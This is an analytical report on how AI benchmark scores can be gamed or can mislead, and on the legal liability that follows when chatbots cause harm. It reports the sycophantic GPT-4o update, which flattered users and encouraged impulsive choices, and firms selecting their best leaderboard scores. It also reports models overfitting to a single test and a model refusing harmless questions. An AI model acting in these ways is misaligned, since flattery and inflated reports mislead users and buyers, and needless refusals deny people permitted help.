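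Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended this work, though not as a strict replication, in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, built word lists to detect those values, and applied the lists to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision again emphasised performance, generalisation and novelty. But mentions of seven of the ten values increased in AI-related fields over the decade, so attention to performance does not seem to have simply crowded out the other values.

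This is weak evidence against displacement, because researchers may have learned to claim more merits in the same abstract. Word lists also miss values that writers express indirectly. Birhane and colleagues tried automatic methods and found that the results were skewed towards the values that are easiest to spot.

### A leaderboard that companies could test in private

Companies have more to gain from a high place in a public ranking than from praise in a paper. The best-known ranking of language models in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, where anyone could type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena used a statistical method to turn the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. A model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties.

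Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions at once and could publish the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. No academic laboratory tested any unreleased versions in that period.

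Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version has a true score of 1,200, but luck in the voting typically moves a measured score about 10 points up or down (one standard deviation). A company that tests one version will publish a score of 1,200 on average. The best of ten will average about 1,215, and the best of 27 about 1,220.

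The size of this effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they give a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new people vote on the published model.

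The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two such scores gains 17 points without improving its model. The gain would fade only if enough new votes came in before customers or journalists looked at the ranking.

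Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. LMArena argues more convincingly here that a company that uses voters to find its best model is using a benchmark as intended. The argument fails if voters prefer something that other users don't need. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a model on a fixed amount of data and changing only how much of it came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that the result can't be read as a gain on the Arena itself, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one style of test without getting much better elsewhere.

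Part of the dispute is about definitions. LMArena said that 40.9 per cent of the models were open and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting only 8.8 per cent. The lower figure covers only models with open code and data. Singh and colleagues list models with only open weights separately, at 29.7 per cent, which brings the total to almost 39. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI.

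LMArena says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised to state this more clearly and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores. Buyers could have used those scores to see how often a company's attempts fail, and the promised label doesn't reveal them either.

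A buyer could also get a different model from the one voters liked. The Verge reported in April 2025 that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in second place on the Arena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the version Meta had released. Meta had mentioned this in the small print. All this is good evidence that a ranking influenced which models companies built and showed, but it isn't evidence that Meta skipped a safety test or hid a document to climb the ranking, because nobody outside the company knows what its engineers would otherwise have done.

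### What a benchmark's name promises

Even an honest ranking helps only if the test measures what its name suggests, a property researchers call construct validity. An insurer might see that a model scored 95 per cent on a test called "insurance reasoning" and assume it can advise customers. If the questions came from a multiple-choice exam for brokers, the score would show little about how well the model would answer a customer who writes two confused paragraphs about a burst pipe.

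In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these articles, 78 per cent defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the articles (53 per cent) offered any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to.

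Reusing old questions can distort a benchmark score in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks take questions from AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on these questions may still fail on the awkward figures in a real household claim.

Only 16 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one supplier's chatbot answers 270 of 300 questions correctly and another's answers 276 of a different 300, they score 90 and 92 per cent. With samples of this size, chance alone often produces a two-point gap, and the gap would have to be nearly five points before a buyer should give it much weight. A buyer who sees only the two scores could choose the second supplier because of a difference that may be due to chance.

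Safety scores can also mislead because they may rise when a company trains a bigger model, even if it did nothing specifically about safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures this effect. The researchers scored 26 chat models on general ability, using the weighted mix of 12 ordinary benchmarks that best captured the differences between the models. They then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in roughly the same order. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean exactly the same order.

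They found high correlations for many safety benchmarks, including 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, two tests that developers use to measure "alignment" with human preferences. Ordinary ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so by this measure the two alignment tests look much like tests of ability.

A safety score can be accurate even if it correlates highly with general ability. A more capable model may cause fewer accidents, and the insurer benefits whatever the reason. But the company can't cite the score as proof that its safety work succeeded. The models in the study also ranged from very small to very large, which tends to raise correlations. A safety score might be more informative among the few strong models that a buyer would compare. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't prove a safety benchmark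 is good, since a badly designed test could also produce one. They recommend that the makers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with general ability, which would take them little effort.

### How 97 per cent becomes 86

Most benchmarks give a model one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can be right every time. It has 544 easy questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. A typical question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

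The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times and worked out the chance that four tries picked at random from the six would all be right. Under this strict standard, a model that gets five of the six right has a consistency of one third on that question, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake. Multiplying the figures for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

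| Model, at its highest tested effort | Right on one try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on one try, but averaged only 85.8 per cent when all 16 answers in a group of four questions had to be right. Random mistakes on 3 per cent of tries would give an even lower figure, about 61 per cent, but real mistakes cluster on particular questions. If a model always failed the same 3 per cent of the 544 questions (16 or 17), and each was in a different group, about 12 per cent of the groups would contain a failure and 88 per cent would not, which is close to the actual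 result. In most groups where a leading model made mistakes, it made them on just one of the four questions.

The insurer needs both figures. Each customer usually asks once, so the one-try rate predicts how many will get a wrong answer. At 97 per cent, 50,000 chats would produce about 1,500 wrong answers. The stricter figure shows how many topics the chatbot handles reliably, however a customer phrases the question.

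The test exaggerates the problem in some respects. Its makers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the models would probably do better on a random set of easy questions. Visual errors accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, but an insurance chatbot deals mainly with text. On text-only groups, the nine best models were right all 16 times in 83 to 97 per cent of cases. Human testers got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right with one try each, and they were not tested on repeated questions.

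Some of the failures, however, resemble the 60-day error. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with one changed detail. A chatbot trained on many policies with a 60-day limit could similarly answer 60 when the policy says 30.

Many models can spend more or less computing effort on reasoning before they answer, and less effort is usually cheaper. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its chance of being right at least once stayed near 100 per cent, but its chance of being right all 16 times fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent. A software company might be tempted to save money by lowering the effort, and could do so without changing the name of the model it advertises.

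### Checks that the tests leave out

A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still give customers no way to check its answers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examines whether benchmarks reward chatbots for helping users check an answer, such as by citing a source or clearly stating doubt. Two outside coders rated 16 well-known benchmarks on eight features of real use, giving 0 if a feature was absent, 1 if it was partly measured and 2 if it was properly measured.

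All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for helping users check an answer. Fifteen also scored 0 for letting users control how the model reaches an answer, while τ-bench scored 1. In τ-bench, a model serves a simulated customer, using tools and following company policies. It was the only benchmark in the main group of ten to get full marks for a realistic workflow. The researchers chose both the benchmarks and the features, and a different list might have produced higher scores, but the selection is unlikely to explain a zero in all 16 cases.

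Benchmark scores don't reward this feature, but that doesn't prove that developers neglect it. In a second experiment, the researchers told three models to help users check their answers and rated the results on the same scale. Claude Opus 4.7's rating rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A buyer therefore can't assume that an instruction to cite the policy booklet will work equally well with every model, and none of the 16 benchmark scores would help it find out how well a given model responds.

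*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness of scores for closed services. If a service does well at arithmetic, an outsider can't tell whether the model or a built-in calculator did the calculations. The difference may not matter to the insurer while it uses the whole service, but it should matter if the software company rents only the model and cites a score that the developer achieved with its own tools switched on.

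Michaelov and colleagues also observe that developers report ever higher performance while publishing less and less about their systems. They attribute this to competition. A company with strong rivals wants high scores to attract customers and also wants to keep its methods secret, so it could do both without the scores displacing disclosure. The falling averages in the Foundation Model Transparency Index do not establish displacement either, because they do not connect a company's benchmark results to what it stopped disclosing.

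In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest a more direct way that good scores could weaken checks, much like the one Basir describes in a public agency. People rely on a system more each time it works, although the reasons to rely on it haven't grown, a problem they call "calibration debt." Failures are too rare to restore people's doubts, and may first appear in a case with serious consequences. The article offers a framework but no new data, so it explains how checks could weaken, not how often they do.

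### An update that users liked

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

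OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful, including fresher data and better use of memory. It had also added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In this kind of training, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery under control.

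Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Those users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

OpenAI had to decide whether some experts' misgivings, which they couldn't quantify, were reason enough to hold back a GPT-4o update with good scores. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The experts had not specifically warned of sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not measure it as part of its launch process.

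By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from users' reactions that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if they were hard to measure and A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on checks, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It had not properly announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

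This is much closer to proof of displacement than a falling transparency average, because the same people saw both the scores and the concern and acted on the scores. The evidence for what caused the model's behaviour is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The account also comes from the company itself, although it had little to gain from inventing such a mistake.

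The failure came from a large gap in OpenAI's measurements and a rule of thumb that gave a vague worry less weight than a number. Users' complaints, which are also a kind of result, exposed the problem within days, and a test for flattery before the launch might have exposed it sooner. The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI should have ignored its numbers.

### Paying for each resolved query

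A supplier's income can depend directly on a score. In 2023 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, began charging 99 cents for each query its chatbot Fin resolved. Its competitor Zendesk announced a similar scheme in 2024. According to Intercom's help pages, a query counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Under this definition, the insurer would have paid 99 cents for the answer that misled the policyholder.

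The arrangement benefits the insurer, which pays nothing when the chatbot gives up, and gives the supplier a reason to fix common failures. If the supplier charged per user or per month, it could collect the same money for a chatbot that rarely helped.

But charging per resolution also penalises caution. If the software company adds a rule that passes a chat to a human whenever two booklets conflict, and this happens in 5 per cent of the insurer's 50,000 chats, the company loses payment for 2,500 resolutions, or $2,475 a year. The insurer also has to pay a clerk perhaps $6 for each of those chats, or $15,000 in all. The rule would have protected the policyholder, but neither company gains from it in the short run. The insurer gains only if it counts the later complaints and disputed claims that the rule prevents.

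A penalty for mistakes could correct this, but it might have to be surprisingly large. For example, an answer might have a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and the software company might earn 99 cents if it lets the chatbot answer and nothing if it calls a human. If the insurer checks one chat in 50, the chance of catching a mistake is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6 per cent, so the penalty would have to exceed $165 before the company did better by calling a human. Checking more chats would allow a smaller penalty. If the insurer checked one in five, the threshold would fall to $16.50.

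These sums show what the contracts encourage, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, but not what suppliers have done. No published study seems to compare error rates or record-keeping between suppliers that charge per resolution and those that charge a fixed fee. A supplier could make such a study fairly simple by moving some buyers, chosen at random, to per-resolution pricing and having outside reviewers read samples of chats from both groups. Until then, a buyer can at least ask who decides that a query is resolved, how long the customer has to come back, and whether a later complaint cancels the charge.

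### Numbers that expose failures

Scores have also revealed problems that nobody would have found by reading documents. Singh and colleagues needed the Arena's own records to show how companies used it. Humanity's First Exam found that Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points on the strictest measure because it refused harmless questions, a problem its makers could then investigate.

An operator who watches only throughput, the number of answers per second, can think a service is improving while nearly every customer waits too long. Atinafu, Lin and Cohen (2026), in *Improving LLM performance through black-box online tuning*, measured how many requests a small language model could handle. As they increased the number of simultaneous requests to 16, throughput kept rising slightly. But the number of answers that arrived within 1.2 seconds fell from about 9 per second at eight simultaneous requests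 to 0.27 per second at 16.

One proposal is to add information about speed and sustainability to factsheets, documents in which a supplier describes an AI system's purpose, accuracy and limits. The speed information would focus on the slowest 1 per cent of requests, and the sustainability information would include the system's use of resources. A disclosure document would then include a performance score, so the two needn't compete. The proposal's experiments used three small models and, in the main test, a single repeated prompt, so they show that such figures can be collected but not what a large commercial service would report.

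Atinafu and colleagues also warn that organisations under pressure to produce answers faster may set aside transparency and explanation, though they didn't test this. Faster answers may also be less consistent. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon's chance of being right all 16 times on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5 per cent at high effort to 55.1 per cent at low effort. If a factsheet listed only response times, a supplier could improve its figures by turning the effort down. The insurer should therefore ask for speed and consistency measured at the same effort setting, and for notice if the supplier changes that setting.

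## Who has been held responsible when a service caused harm

A supplier's speed and consistency figures may help the insurer prevent future mistakes, but a policyholder whose flood claim has been rejected needs to know who has to pay. Tribunals and regulators have answered that question for only a few services, and the most similar case was about a plane ticket rather than an insurance claim.

### The airline and its chatbot

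Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the page linked in the answer ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

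In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the dispute as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt, the customer, had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

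Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline's defence based on its contract terms failed because it didn't produce them.

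He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two adding mistakes in the decision seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

The decision is famous, but its legal significance is limited. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Rivers found the airline careless without seeing any evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline provided none. A company that produced good test records or its contract could defend itself better. Nobody asked whether another company had supplied the chatbot and should share the cost.

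The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably didn't use a large language model. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so the home insurer would have trouble arguing that its chatbot alone was to blame for the 60 days. It would have a better argument than Air Canada on one point, because the policyholder had the correct limit in her policy booklet, and a court might expect her to read a contract more carefully than a web page.

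### When the advertised figure is the problem

Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and two American companies for their claims to customers about their products' accuracy.

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The Texas Attorney General's office investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals.

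Pieces denied wrongdoing. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picked summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe error, and a doctor reviewed those. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it provides weak evidence that the severe error rate was below 1 in 100,000. If the second AI flags only half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the reported one. Even if it flags all of them, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low.

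Texas and Pieces settled in September 2024. Pieces paid nothing, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). If Pieces advertises a figure like the disputed one in the next five years, it must define the figure and explain how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces must also warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. The company told HIPAA Journal that it still believed its rate was accurate, and no court has decided whether it was.

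The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had stronger evidence against Workado, a company that sold a program for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the program's model was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing text. It correctly identified about 53 per cent of non-academic AI-generated text.

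An FTC official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The comparison is a little loose, because the 53 per cent figure does not include how often the detector wrongly labelled human writing as AI-generated. But 53 per cent is so far below the advertised 98 per cent that the advertisement would be hard to defend under any reasonable test.

Workado settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing, CyberScoop reports. The order doesn't require the company to pay anything. Workado can't make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence and post a description of it within a day of making a claim. It also had to email customers about the settlement. The FTC approved the order by three votes to none, and it lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

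In both cases the company was held responsible because of the number it had published. American law requires a company to have evidence for a performance claim when it makes the claim, so the FTC didn't need to find a student or copywriter whom the detector had wrongly accused. The software company behind the insurer's chatbot would have the same problem as Workado if it advertised "99 per cent accurate on questions about cover" after testing only questions about car insurance, and it could lose a case even if no customer had been harmed.

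It is unclear how much evidence is enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators to want information about both a model's training and its testing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). The rule also gives companies a reason not to publish error rates, since they only have to defend the figures they publish. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to remove even an honest figure from its website.

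### Families against chatbot developers

Claims over deaths are much harder to resolve because families must show that a conversation contributed to what someone did. Megan Garcia brought the first major case in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14 and lived in Florida, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had close ties to the company.

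Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, declining to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She also accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under this approach, a family could sue over missing age checks, for example, but would have more trouble suing over an opinion the chatbot expressed. Google also had to stay in the case, partly because it had allegedly supplied a component.

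That ruling only allowed the case to continue. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app had caused any of the deaths. By then Character Technologies had barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide over several months. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. The negligence claim requires the family to show that OpenAI didn't take reasonable care, but the strict liability claim doesn't. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that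 ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. It added that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. That count is relevant but not enough to settle the matter, because it leaves out what else ChatGPT wrote in those conversations.

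San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, then grouped the Raines' case with 11 others before one judge and paused all 12 until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. There are good reasons to group the cases, since the families rely on much the same evidence and separate judges might contradict one another. But it tied the Raines' timetable to those of the other families, most of whom had filed months later.

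The petition for coordination focuses on ChatGPT's design, including a memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner and a tendency to affirm whatever users felt. OpenAI had withdrawn one GPT-4o update because it flattered users. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI knew about the tendency, but it does not show that the tendency caused a particular death.

By December 2026, the group of lawsuits against OpenAI had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

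Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His mother's estate is suing in the California group, and his own estate sued separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused to pause the federal case in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in it. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

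OpenAI has another defence when the victim never used ChatGPT. A woman sued it in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. Whether it could have known depends on what he typed and whether anyone or anything at OpenAI flagged it, so the chat logs could be important evidence.

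### What a bankruptcy leaves for claimants

A family that wins a lawsuit may still not be paid if the company is bankrupt. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company cites both high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities".

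The company chose Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating while it sells or reorganises its business. The filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. People who say it harmed them must file claims in the bankruptcy case by a deadline, and may get nothing if they miss it. Families whose settlements were paid well before October can probably keep the money, but those still waiting for payment must seek it alongside the company's other creditors.

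Lenders with a right to particular assets get paid from those assets first, and the costs of the bankruptcy also come before ordinary creditors. Suppose that leaves $15 million for $75 million in remaining claims. Each creditor would get 20 cents per dollar, so a family with a $2 million claim would get $400,000. Liability insurance could add to that. The family could also collect from a solvent co-defendant such as Google, because the pause on lawsuits generally protects only the bankrupt company. Claimants therefore have a practical reason to sue more than one company in the supply chain.

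A buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, the company announced in December, though the court still had to approve the sale. Buyers in such sales usually take the business free of old claims, including lawsuits, and the money goes to creditors.

On 14 October, state attorneys general had warned the court about the sale. Their notice listed unresolved safety and privacy problems but was not a formal objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In November, 42 of them objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except data from under-18s. Deleting the excluded chats might protect children's privacy but could also destroy evidence that their families need, so the court would have to make sure someone preserves the chats.

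### Safety claims and a late-reported incident

Governments can sue over a company's claims even when a family would struggle to prove what caused a death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the separate but coordinated lawsuits that eight US states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents, and of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

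The states' claim against OpenAI extends the approach in the Workado case from a percentage to a general description. It is harder to prove, because a test can refute a figure of 98 per cent, while people can disagree about what "trustworthy" means. The states cite whistleblowers' statements and easily bypassed safeguards as evidence that OpenAI knew its claims were too strong. They still have to prove these allegations.

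The FTC is investigating similar issues under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena compels a company to hand over evidence but isn't a finding that the company broke the law, and the FTC could close the investigation without bringing a case.

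The states' complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about a July 2026 incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI has therefore told the public something about the incident, but a public admission isn't the same as a prompt warning to the people affected. The rules on who must warn whom come from several laws:

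| Who would be told | By whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | No deadline in the AI laws covered so far |
| California's emergency office | OpenAI | Within 15 days, but only for certain incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone |
| European Commission | OpenAI | Without undue delay after a serious incident, if the AI Act covers the testing |
| An EU data protection authority | Hugging Face | Within 72 hours of learning that personal data had leaked, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
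| People in the EU whose data had leaked | Hugging Face | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |

The company whose systems are affected can have firmer duties to notify people than the company whose models were involved, but it can't warn anyone until it learns of the incident. If OpenAI noticed first, the date it contacted Hugging Face would matter more than the date of any public statement. An audit trail could show when OpenAI's staff first knew, while a later account from the company might not. A business that rents a model can ask for a contract that sets a deadline for such warnings.

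### A defective chatbot under EU law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could make some claims easier than they were in the American cases. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's computers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and national governments must write it into their own laws.

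Suppose a customer with a flooded kitchen asks the insurer's chatbot whether she can turn the electricity back on. The answer is yes, and she gets a severe electric shock. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

She could sue the software company as the chatbot's manufacturer, and the model's developer if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer, so the insurer risks being treated as one by calling the chatbot "Hanna" and leaving out the supplier. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them.

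A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The court considers factors such as the instructions, foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning. A warning not to use the chatbot for electrical advice would help the software company, though perhaps not much if customers with flooded kitchens predictably ask for such advice anyway. The company also can't avoid liability on the grounds that the defect appeared only after an update it controlled.

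She would normally have to prove the defect and the causal link. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. In some situations the court presumes what she can't prove, unless the company shows otherwise:

| The court presumes | When | In the kitchen case |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company doesn't disclose the evidence that the court ordered | It refuses to hand over the chat log |
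| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Difficult, because few such rules apply to this chatbot |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The answer contradicted itself about the power |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | She followed advice to turn on the power and got a shock |
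| A defect, a causal link or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and what she needs to prove is likely | Experts can't explain the answer, but the chatbot often repeats it in tests |

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so a company that never kept chat logs might avoid the first presumption. The last row could help her in that case, particularly if she had saved a screenshot.

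It is least clear whether a wrong answer makes software defective. The Directive's introduction excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that inaccurate advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured.

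A chatbot's supplier would no doubt cite that case. The customer could reply that a newspaper only prints a columnist's advice, whereas the chatbot's software produces the answers itself. The customer's argument seems stronger, because the Directive would have little effect on chatbots if it excluded every harmful answer. The court hasn't decided this question yet.

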